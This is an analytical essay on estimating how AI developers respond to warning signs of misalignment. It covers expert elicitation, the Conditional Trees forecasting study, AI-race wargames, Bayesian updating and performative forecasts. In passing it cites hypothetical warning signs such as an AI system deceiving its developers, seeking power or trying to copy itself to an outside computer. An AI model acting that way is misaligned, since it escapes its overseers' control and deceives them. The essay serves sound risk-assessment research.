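Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probabilities from experts. Murray and colleagues include one in their general method for modeling AI risk, which has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios to model.
2. Break each scenario into quantities that an expert could estimate.
3. Estimate those quantities for a world without AI.
4. Choose indicators of what an AI system can do, such as its score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks).
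5. Ask experts how the quantities change as the indicator rises.
6. Combine the answers by simulation.

The experts give their estimates through the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate). Each expert answers alone, the group discusses the answers, each expert revises, and the analyst combines the revised answers. Skilled forecasters join the discussion to question the experts' reasoning. Every answer has four parts: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between them. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence.

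In a typical question, experts read a description of the hardest benchmark task that an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system would be to develop a certain kind of malware. They do this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, and the analyst draws a curve through their answers.

Murray and colleagues have tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. A modeller could adapt it to a human response node by replacing the five tasks with five warning signs, ranging from one odd answer in a test to an attempt by the system to copy itself to an outside computer. For each sign, experts would estimate the probability that a particular developer holds back the system. The curve would show how serious a sign has to be before the experts expect the developer to act. Their baseline could be how often companies withdraw other products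 after a safety warning.

Murray and colleagues draw all the numbers for each simulation run from a single expert. This avoids the problem with the MTAIR version of Carlsmith's argument, which drew its inputs independently. Suppose one expert thinks developers test well and act on the results, and gives 0.9 for both the detection rate and the probability of holding after an alarm. Another expert gives 0.3 for both. If the developer never holds after silence, the running example's risk averages about 6.0% across the two experts. Mixing their answers would give 6.8%, partly because some runs would include developers who test well and then ignore what they find, which neither expert expects.

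Building one model this way can take up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and the field at risk. Murray and colleagues therefore also tried instructing language models to answer as five different cybersecurity experts. When they based the estimates on each of two similar benchmarks in turn, the answers differed by at most 3.6 percentage points. The simulated experts also agreed closely with one of two groups of human experts on trends and reasons. These results suggest that the estimates are consistent, but they could still be inaccurate. A language model estimating how a board would treat an alarm can presumably only repeat what people have written about companies, and few people write about boards from firsthand experience.

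One of their checks is worth copying. Before sending twelve probabilities to a cybersecurity expert for review, they replaced three with false values and wrote false reasons to match. The expert, who could draw on experience of real attacks, objected to all three. If an expert on AI companies accepted a false 80% as readily as a false 20% for the chance that a board delays a release, the modeller would learn that they should not rely much on the expert's own figure.

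### The conditional trees study

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, looked for events that would change people's minds about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. It counts fewer than 5,000 survivors as extinction. A conditional tree is a small Bayesian network that leads to one final question, such as the one about extinction.

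Researchers interviewed three superforecasters (people with exceptional records of short-term prediction) and 21 experts on AI and existential risk. In about an hour, each interviewee estimated the probability of extinction and named events that would raise or lower it. The team turned these events into 75 questions. After a first round of ratings that took about a minute per question, the team chose 13 questions for the main survey, including two popular ones from forecasting websites. Eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each question and later answered some extra ones. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions.

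On average, the experts initially put the probability of extinction at about 17% and the superforecasters at 0.25%. This table gives the four questions most relevant to human response. Each multiplier shows how much the probability of extinction would rise, on average, if the event happened.

| Event | Superforecasters: probability | Superforecasters: multiplier | Experts: probability | Experts: multiplier |
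|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, an inquiry, a panel or the company itself reports that a top company's AI system behaved deceptively | 32% | 3.2 | 66% | 1.1 |
| By 2050, developers try to disable an AI system costing over $5 million because it seeks power | 38% | 2.4 | 54% | 1.4 |
| By 2050, AI unintentionally kills over a million people, and a panel finds that the global response hasn't noticeably reduced the risk of a repeat | 6% | 23 | Not asked | Not asked |
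| By 2070, AI spending is high, experts find alignment very difficult, and politicians pay too little attention to safety | 38% | 1.3 | 19% | 4.2 |

A modeller can't copy any of these probabilities into a human response node. The 6% is the probability that a disaster happens and the response is ineffective, whereas the node requires the probability of an ineffective response given a disaster. If the superforecasters think a disaster has an 8% chance of happening, the 6% means they expect the response to fail three times out of four. If they think the chance is 30%, they expect it to fail only one time in five. The survey would have had to include a separate question about the probability of a disaster to distinguish these views.

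Both groups of forecasters would become more worried if developers tried to disable a power-seeking system. Disabling it is presumably the right thing to do, but the attempt would reveal that the system was seeking power. McCaslin and colleagues did not limit the events in their trees to causes, so the multiplier of 2.4 measures what forecasters would learn from the attempt, and it is not a reason for a government to discourage shutdowns.

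### One forecaster's opinion in the average

The averages can also be inconsistent with each other. An event with a probability of 6% can multiply the total risk by at most 1/0.06, or about 17, because with any larger multiplier the risk through that event alone would exceed the total. Yet the table gives a multiplier of 23. McCaslin and colleagues say that one strong opinion raised this question's score.

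They give the details for a similar question, about AI systems that by 2030 shut large numbers of people out of their bank accounts, elections, housing or other parts of ordinary life. One superforecaster gave this a probability of 0.5% but would raise the probability of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened, a multiplier of 100. The other seven gave it an average probability of 18% and an average multiplier of about 1. The group's averages are therefore 16% and 13, which match no forecaster's opinion and break the rule about the largest possible multiplier.

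That superforecaster also dominates the study's main measure, which McCaslin and colleagues call value of information. Their version doesn't involve a decision. It measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move their beliefs. If U is extinction and c is the event, it is

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U))

where D measures the distance between a new probability q and an old one p:

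D(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

They then divide by what the forecaster would gain from learning for certain whether extinction will happen, which is the most any answer could achieve. For the superforecaster with the hundredfold increase, this gives 0.0020 / 0.0079, or 25%. The average for all eight was 3.55%, and nearly nine-tenths of that comes from this one person.

A high score on this measure doesn't make a question useful for decisions. In the running example, an alarm triples the probability of misalignment but is worth nothing to a developer whose L is 2, because that developer deploys either way.

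### How the response drops out of the question

Several interviewees had human responses in mind, but the team often left them out of the final questions. One expert described a warning shot in which AI locks people out of control over their own lives and the authorities react with a poor workaround or "security theater". The final question covers only the lockout. Another expert imagined a major AI disaster that leads the United States, China and other countries to coordinate closely on alignment. The final question asks whether an international body with a budget of at least $20 million will exist by 2050, with the United States and China as members and leaders who understand the risk. Such a body would count even without a disaster. This question wasn't in the main survey, so the study has no detailed forecasts for it.

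The team had good reason to simplify, because a forecasting question needs an answer that nobody can dispute later, and people will dispute whether a response was adequate. The question about a million deaths still includes the response and has a panel of experts judge it, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as events.

The estimates were also unstable. In a follow-up survey in early 2024, seven of the superforecasters gave an average extinction probability of 0.94%, almost four times the earlier figure. Five hadn't changed their minds. The other two had each raised their estimates about fourfold, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. No difference in score between individual questions was statistically significant in either group.

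McCaslin and colleagues add that there is little evidence on whether people can make accurate conditional forecasts, and that many of their forecasters at first gave answers that contradicted one another. Most research on forecasting accuracy covers questions that resolve within two years, whereas the earliest questions in the main survey resolve in 2030. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a public online set of ten forecasting questions from the study, stays open until July 2100.

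For a response node, questions with shorter time horizons would be better. A modeller could ask forecasters, "If this developer reports a serious sign of misalignment in the next twelve months, will it delay a release by at least a month?" and then ask how likely a delay is if it reports no such sign. The difference between the two probabilities is an estimate of r − s, which determines how much a better alarm is worth. After a few years, the modeller would know which forecasters to trust.

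### Watching people play

Games let researchers watch people make decisions under pressure. Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build radically transformative AI, which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Usually, two teams play governments and two play technology companies. Each turn, every team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort between projects without knowing what the others are doing, and it can keep some of its choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often with dice.

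*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. The evidence comes from the game's three senior facilitators. A colleague who hadn't run any of the games led a structured elicitation, in which each facilitator listed observations alone before all three sorted them into groups. They identified twelve recurring patterns, several of which matter for models of human response.

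| What recurred in play | What a modeller might change |
|---|---|
| Companies stressed safety to governments but often gave it low priority internally | Treat a company's public statements as weak evidence of what it will do |
| Governments reacted to the problems of the last generation of AI | Add a delay between the warning and the response |
| In the few games with an agreement to slow down or develop AI jointly, teams often broke it | Separate signing an agreement from keeping it |
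| The side that was behind often attacked to stop the leader from deploying | Let a response to danger create a new danger |
| A change of president in the United States often disrupted trust and agreements | Allow the response to change after an election |

The result closest to the running example is that no team delayed deploying radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players had a background in AI safety. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered a team the chance to delay when it was about to deploy.

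This would be strong evidence if each game were a fair sample of what real developers do. If we count all 43 games as refusals to delay and assume no prior knowledge, the formula that Barrett and colleagues used for nuclear launches gives a probability of delay of 1/45, or about 2%. Using 2% in the running example, whether or not there was an alarm, gives a risk of 9.8%.

But players and executives face different incentives. Teams have formal victory conditions and often reach the most advanced AI on the final turn, so players don't face the consequences of deploying it. A player who delays misses the climax of the game, while an executive who delays loses revenue but also avoids the risk of dying in a catastrophe or going to prison for causing one.

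The rules also produce some of the patterns. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and they then observed that companies usually outpace governments. Similarly, they report that it is harder to nationalize AI companies in the United States than in China, but the rules require American teams that try it to pass extra checks. These assumptions may be good, but seeing them again in the results doesn't make them more likely to be true.

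The 43 games are also not independent. The three facilitators helped design the game, shared lessons with one another and wrote up the results. They completed the standard record form for only 17 games, so the record of the others depends largely on client reports and memory. They recruited players largely by word of mouth, mostly from groups already interested in AI strategy and risk. At least 39 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. The players might therefore be more cautious than real executives, which would make their refusal to delay more worrying. They might also have come wanting to experience a race and played accordingly.

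A modeller can allow for all this by asking how surprising the record would be under different views of real developers. Suppose the modeller thinks it equally likely that developers usually hold back dangerous systems and that they rarely do. Because the game encourages deployment, a record with no delays might have an 80% chance of occurring if real developers usually hold, and a 95% chance if they rarely do. The probability that they rarely hold then rises from 50% to

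0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%

The two likelihoods are invented, but the calculation shows why 43 games can count for less than one well-documented decision by a real board.

Games could provide better numbers if researchers ran them as experiments. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe a type of wargame in which the designer varies the conditions to see how decisions change. Half the groups might get a clear alarm and half a vague one, or half might have a way to verify that their rivals are holding too. Because the artificial incentives would affect both halves, the difference between them could be informative even if the overall rate of holding was far lower than in reality. A modeller could also use the games to estimate how sensitive players are to costs, which is an input to the quantal response model.

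### What a handful of cases can settle

Real decisions don't have the artificial incentives of a game, but there are few of them to study. Murray and colleagues considered basing their estimates on reports of AI incidents but decided there were too few for statistics. One alternative is to look at other technologies, though the estimate then depends largely on which ones the modeller picks. Gruetzemacher and colleagues give examples of governments acting slowly. Death rates from car accidents began to bottom out only after about a century of regulation, and social media went unregulated for over a decade. Carlsmith's precedents are nuclear power and human cloning, which are examples of restraint.

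A record of AI developers' own decisions would be more relevant. For each case, it should give the warning sign, what the developer did, how long any delay lasted, and how the public found out. Suppose a modeller finds five such cases, and the developer held back its system in four of them. What should the modeller believe about r, the probability that a developer holds back its system after an alarm?

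The answer depends on the prior, which is what the modeller believed beforehand. A convenient way to write a prior is as a number of imaginary earlier cases, with a holds and b deployments. After k holds in n real cases, the new estimate is

(a + k) / (a + b + n)

Someone with no idea what r is might use a = 1 and b = 1, which makes every value of r equally likely. A skeptic might use a = 1 and b = 4. An expert whose best guess is 70%, and who is 90% sure that r lies between about 45% and 90%, would use roughly a = 7 and b = 3. This puts elicited answers on the same scale as the record, so that expert's opinion counts for as much as ten cases, twice the size of the real record. In the last column, the developer still holds 40% of silent systems.

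| Prior | Estimate before | Estimate after four holds in five cases | 90% range | Risk in the running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 20% | 50% | 25% to 75% | 5.9% |
| No idea | 50% | 71% | 42% to 94% | 4.7% |
| Expert | 70% | 73% | 53% to 90% | 4.6% |

The skeptic's estimate has changed a lot, but the skeptic still can't say whether developers hold more often than not. For the modeller who started with no idea, the 90% range for r corresponds to a risk of 3.5% to 6.3%. Even this range assumes that the five cases are independent. If four of them come from one company, they are mostly evidence about that company.

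### Cases that never become public

The calculation also assumes that the five cases are typical. Outsiders usually hear about a warning sign because a developer discloses it, and a developer has more reason to disclose a sign it acted on than one it ignored. Suppose developers hold half the time, and disclose 80% of the cases in which they hold and 20% of the cases in which they go ahead. Out of 100 cases, the public then hears about 40 holds and 10 deployments. Four-fifths of the public cases are holds, the same share as in the modeller's record. The record therefore fits a developer who holds half the time at least as well as one who holds 80% of the time and discloses everything.

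Some signs are never counted as cases because an engineer explains them away before anyone calls them a warning. The US military's old counts of missile alarms included the ones that staff dismissed, but a modeller who compiles a record from company announcements and news reports has no such total. If developers had quietly ignored another fifteen signs, the true record would be four holds in twenty cases, and the modeller who started with no idea of r's value would estimate it at 23% instead of 71%.

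What counts as holding matters as much as how often it happens. The running example assumes that holding makes a misaligned system ten times less likely to cause a catastrophe. A two-week pause may not achieve that. Suppose the developer fixes the problem in half of all pauses and deploys the same system a little later in the other half. Holding then does half as much good. With r at 71%, the risk is about 7.4%, compared with 4.7% if every pause were as good as a permanent hold. A record should therefore include what the developer changed before resuming, not just how long it paused.

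How much a developer stood to lose by pausing also matters. A developer that gives up two weeks of training on an experimental system has shown that it will accept a small loss, but not that it would give up a year's revenue while a competitor takes its customers. Five pauses under little competitive pressure would be poor evidence of what either company in the two-developer example would do if it expected its rival to deploy. A modeller could record the estimated cost of each delay and give the most weight to the most expensive ones, though these will also be the rarest.

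### Rules that change

AI developers also publish rules for their own behavior, which a modeller might use instead of guessing. Murray and colleagues explain that the leading companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and name the safeguards each threshold requires. If a framework says the company will pause when it lacks those safeguards, a modeller could treat the rule as the company's policy and assign a probability close to 1 that the company will follow it.

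But the company that wrote the rule can usually rewrite it. The 2025 frameworks that Murray and colleagues cite were already version 2.2 for Anthropic and the second version for OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Whether a revision makes a rule stricter or looser, past decisions under the old rule become weaker evidence about future ones.

Suppose a company holds after 95% of alarms while its rule is in force and after 50% without it. If there is a 30% chance that the company drops the rule before the next alarm, the probability of holding is

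0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.5 ≈ 0.82

and the risk in the running example is 4.2%, compared with 3.4% for a rule that is certain to last.

The chance of a rewrite probably varies over time. A rule doesn't restrict the company while its systems are far below the threshold, so the company has most reason to drop the rule just as it is about to apply. If the chance of a rewrite rises to 60% when a serious alarm is likely, the probability of holding drops to 0.68 and the risk rises to 4.9%. A model can represent this by giving the rule its own chance node, with arrows from commercial pressure and how close the company's systems are to the threshold.

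## When a published forecast changes the response

A modeller who has estimated how a developer responds to alarms will usually publish the resulting risk estimate, and the developer may read it. A developer that learns its new system has a 7% chance of causing a catastrophe might hold back a system it would otherwise have released. Publishing an accurate estimate could therefore soon make it inaccurate.

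### Predictions and warnings

A prediction is a claim about what will happen given how people are likely to act, while a warning is about what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose an engineer thinks a river has a 30% chance of flooding a town this spring if nobody raises the levee, but only a 2% chance overall because the town will almost certainly raise it. She can warn of a 30% risk and predict a 2% risk without contradicting herself. If she says only that "the town is in danger of flooding", her listeners can't tell which she means.

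Schubert (2016), in *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, argues that people often confuse "there will be a disaster if nobody acts" with "there will be a disaster". He thinks this contributes to what he calls sleepwalk bias, underestimating people's efforts to prevent a disaster. His examples include Marx's prediction that the ruling classes would fail to avert a revolution, forecasts of resource shortages, and the Y2K computer bug. Another cause is that extending a trend is easier than working out how people will interrupt it. Forecasters may also have a reason to blur the distinction, because when everybody expects somebody to act, an unconditional prediction of disaster is more alarming and gets more attention than a conditional one.

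The MTAIR members who built the 2023 Analytica model cite sleepwalk bias as one reason that arguments for existential risk may generally be too pessimistic. Users can allow for it in the "outside view" estimate they combine with Carlsmith's six premises. But this adjusts the whole forecast to correct a mistake in one part. Carlsmith's 40% for disempowerment already allows for product recalls, new laws and treaties, so a user who also discounts the total may count the same response twice. Changing the 40% itself would be better.

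Schubert doesn't claim that people always act in time, and a commenter on his post lists cases in which they didn't. Diplomats had more than a month to prevent the First World War. The Titanic took over two and a half hours to sink, but many lifeboats left with empty seats. Before the 2008 financial crisis, traders could feel safe taking large risks because they thought the monetary authorities had learned to prevent recessions, so reassurance added to the danger.

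In a later addition, Schubert lists conditions that make sleepwalking more likely. The disaster may arrive too fast, be hard to observe, or seem less pressing to voters than their other concerns. Preventing it may require cooperation between rivals, or be technically harder than people first thought. He suspects that forecasters don't distinguish enough between dangers that meet these conditions and those that don't. A deceptive AI system that improves quickly while companies race one another meets at least three of the conditions, whereas a slow series of public failures by one company's products might meet none. A single discount for sleepwalk bias would be wrong for at least one of these cases.

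### A forecast that comes true

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible, because people would react to them. Correcting a forecast for that reaction would cause a new reaction, and so on forever. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes the answer given in 1954 by Herbert Simon and, separately, by Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani. Simon studied election forecasts, which can draw voters toward the leader or the underdog, while Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices.

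R(r) is the outcome that follows when a forecaster publishes r, with both numbers between 0 and 1. The forecast comes true if R(r) = r, and such an r is called a fixed point. The theorem is that at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, meaning that it never jumps. The gap R(r) − r can't be negative when r is 0 or positive when r is 1. Since the gap is also continuous, it can't skip over zero, so it must equal zero for some r from 0 to 1, and that forecast comes true.

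In the running example, suppose that the developer reads the published risk r. If the system is misaligned, the developer holds with probability 0.3 + 5r, up to a maximum of 1. The true risk is then

R(r) = 0.10 − 0.09 × (0.3 + 5r) = 0.073 − 0.45r

If modellers ignore the reaction, they assume that the developer holds with probability 0.3 and publish a forecast of 7.3%. The table shows the effect of this forecast and several others.

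| Published risk | Probability of holding a misaligned system | True risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.35 | 6.9% |
| 4.0% | 0.50 | 5.5% |
| 5.0% | 0.55 | 5.0% |
| 7.3% | 0.67 | 4.0% |
| 14% | 1 | 1% |

Publishing the 7.3% forecast makes it wrong, because the worried developer reduces the risk to 4.0%. Publishing 4.0% instead would reassure the developer, and the risk would rise to 5.5%. A forecast of about 5.0% (0.073/1.45) would match the resulting risk.

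Alarm can also make a danger worse. An official who reads that a rival country's AI could overpower every government learns that the technology is powerful as well as dangerous, and may fund a faster program at home. Suppose this pressure lowers the probability that the developer holds to 0.5 − 2r, where r is the published risk. If a modeller ignores the reaction and publishes 5.5%, the true risk rises to 6.5%. A forecast of 6.7% would come true, because it accounts for the reaction it causes.

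### What the theorem does not promise

The modeller has to know R in advance to find the right forecast. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a forecaster may never find the correct one even though it exists. If the developer in the example gives the published risk half as much weight, holding with probability 0.3 + 2.5r, the 5.0% forecast leads to a risk of 6.2%, and the correct forecast would have been 6.0%.

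Trial and error solves this problem only in some cases. A modeller who starts at 7.3% and keeps publishing the risk that the last forecast produced would go to 4.0%, 5.5%, 4.8% and 5.1%, getting closer to the answer each time. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, call it a mistake to read their theorem as a claim about such a sequence. But if the developer is more easily alarmed and holds with probability 0.3 + 12r, again up to 1, the forecast that comes true is 3.5%, and a modeller who starts at 7.3% never reaches it. The risk falls to 1%, the modeller publishes 1%, the risk rises to 6.2%, and the forecasts then alternate between 1% and 6.2%.

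Machine learning has the same problem when a company retrains a model on data that the model has already influenced. For example, a traffic app that predicts an empty road sends drivers to it. In 2020 Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues introduced a framework for this problem, called performative prediction, and proved a condition under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model. For a single probability, with accuracy measured by squared error, this happens if each one-point change in the forecast moves the outcome by less than one point. The outcome moves by 0.45 points for the original developer and 1.08 points for the more easily alarmed one.

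Some critics doubt that human reactions are continuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) cites the view that the theorem therefore rarely applies. Barrow, in a letter to Times Higher Education, objected that Simon's mathematics can't apply to discrete choices. For example, suppose the developer always holds if the published risk is above 5% and always deploys otherwise. Any forecast up to 5% then leads to a risk of 10%, and any higher forecast leads to a risk of 1%, so no forecast is correct.

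This objection is weaker when the modeller doesn't know the developer's threshold. If it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10%, the probability of holding rises smoothly with the forecast, and publishing 5.3% is consistent with everything the modeller knows. A forecaster can also choose between forecasts at random. With the threshold at 5%, the modeller could publish 4.99% for a random four-ninths of systems and 5.01% for the rest, and both the average forecast and the average risk would be 5%. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that forecasters can efficiently find random forecasts that pass a chosen set of accuracy checks, even if reactions change abruptly with the forecast. But in this example every individual forecast is badly wrong, since the risk is 10% after a forecast of 4.99% and 1% after a forecast of 5.01%.

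Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that when there is uncertainty about the economy itself, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even for an otherwise well-behaved economy.

More than one forecast can also be correct. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that publishes the probability of a run on a bank, whose readers withdraw their money if they expect others to. If the newspaper publishes 10%, 60% or 90%, the true probability matches the forecast. But if it publishes 50%, the true probability is a little below 48%, and if it publishes 70%, the true probability is almost 72%, so repeated corrections move the forecast away from 60% and toward 10% or 90%.

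The two-developer example works similarly. If an analyst whom both developers trust publishes a risk of 5.4%, each can infer that its rival will hold after an alarm, so both hold and the forecast comes true. If the analyst publishes 12%, each infers that its rival will always deploy, so both do and that forecast comes true as well. An analyst who can choose between these equally accurate forecasts is influencing the developers' policies and should take responsibility for that.

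### Rewarding forecasters for accuracy

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives forecasters their best expected score when they report what they believe. One common rule penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting a catastrophe as 1 and its absence as 0. The guarantee that honest reporting scores best assumes that the forecast doesn't affect the event.

In the running example, a modeller who publishes the true 5.0% has an expected penalty of 0.048. Publishing 14% lowers the expected penalty to 0.027. This forecast is far too high, but it frightens the developer into always holding a misaligned system. Catastrophe then becomes so rare that the penalty for overestimating it is small. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can reward an inaccurate forecast in this way, even when exactly one forecast would come true.

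In performative prediction, the 5.0% forecast is "stable", because no other forecast would fit the outcomes it produces better. The 14% forecast is "optimal", because it has the smallest error when each forecast is scored on the outcomes it produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish reducing error by learning about the world as it is from reducing it by steering the world toward outcomes that are easier to predict.

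Steering happens to make the developer safer here, so a modeller who wants to prevent catastrophe might be tempted to exaggerate. The blog post *Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* suggests that climate scientists may face a similar temptation, since a forecast that accounts for society's response could weaken the concern that drives it. But in the running example the risk can't exceed 10% whatever the developer does, so anyone who checks the arithmetic will know that 14% is false. If the developer then ignores the modeller's forecasts, the risk returns to 7.3%.

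### What to publish

Most forecasts have too little influence for this to matter. If the developer held with probability 0.3 + 0.1r, the forecast that comes true would be 7.2%, almost the same as the 7.3% from ignoring the reaction. The problem is more serious for a government assessment or a report that a company commissions about its own system.

A modeller who has to publish one number, perhaps for an insurer, should account for the developer's reaction and say so. That gives 5.0%, though its accuracy depends on the modeller's guess about how the developer will react. Publishing the risk both with and without a reaction is more informative. The modeller could warn that the risk is 7.3% if the developer behaves as it did before the forecast, and predict that it is 5.0% with the expected reaction.

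The modeller could also publish two conditional risks, 10% if the developer always deploys and 1% if it always holds. These figures stay correct however the developer reacts, as long as the reaction changes only whether it deploys or holds. If the report also led engineers to repair the system, the modeller would have to recalculate both figures.

*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating* recommends conditional forecasts of this kind for AI. It suggests that people may disagree about the risk partly because they assume different responses, with some expecting strict regulation and others none. Stating the assumed response would show how much of the disagreement is about how people will respond and how much is about the technology.

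Conditional forecasts still influence their readers. If newspapers report only the 10% figure and the developer reacts to it, the risk falls to 2.8%. If they report only the 1% figure, the risk is 6.9%, more than twice as high. The modeller's statements remain correct in both cases.

### Judging a warning afterward

If the modeller publishes a 7.3% risk of catastrophe and the developer responds, 1,000 such systems will cause about 40 catastrophes instead of 73. The forecast was correct for a developer that didn't respond, but a critic who compares only the forecast with the outcome will conclude that the modeller exaggerated.

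The absence of a catastrophe after a strong response is weak evidence about whether the forecast was right. Suppose a critic thinks there is a 50% chance that the running example is accurate and a 50% chance that the danger is imaginary. The developer then decides whether to deploy each of 20 systems, and no catastrophe occurs. If it deployed all 20, the critic's probability that the danger is real falls from 50% to about 11%. If the warning persuaded it to hold all 20, the probability falls only to about 45%, because holding them would usually have prevented a catastrophe even if the danger were real.

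This also means the modeller can't claim every quiet year as a success. Examining the systems the developer held would provide better evidence. The warning was probably sound if about a fifth of them turn out to be misaligned, and probably wasn't if thorough tests find nothing wrong with any. Similarly, a defender of the Y2K warnings should be able to point to faulty code that programmers repaired and show what it would have done on January 1, 2000.
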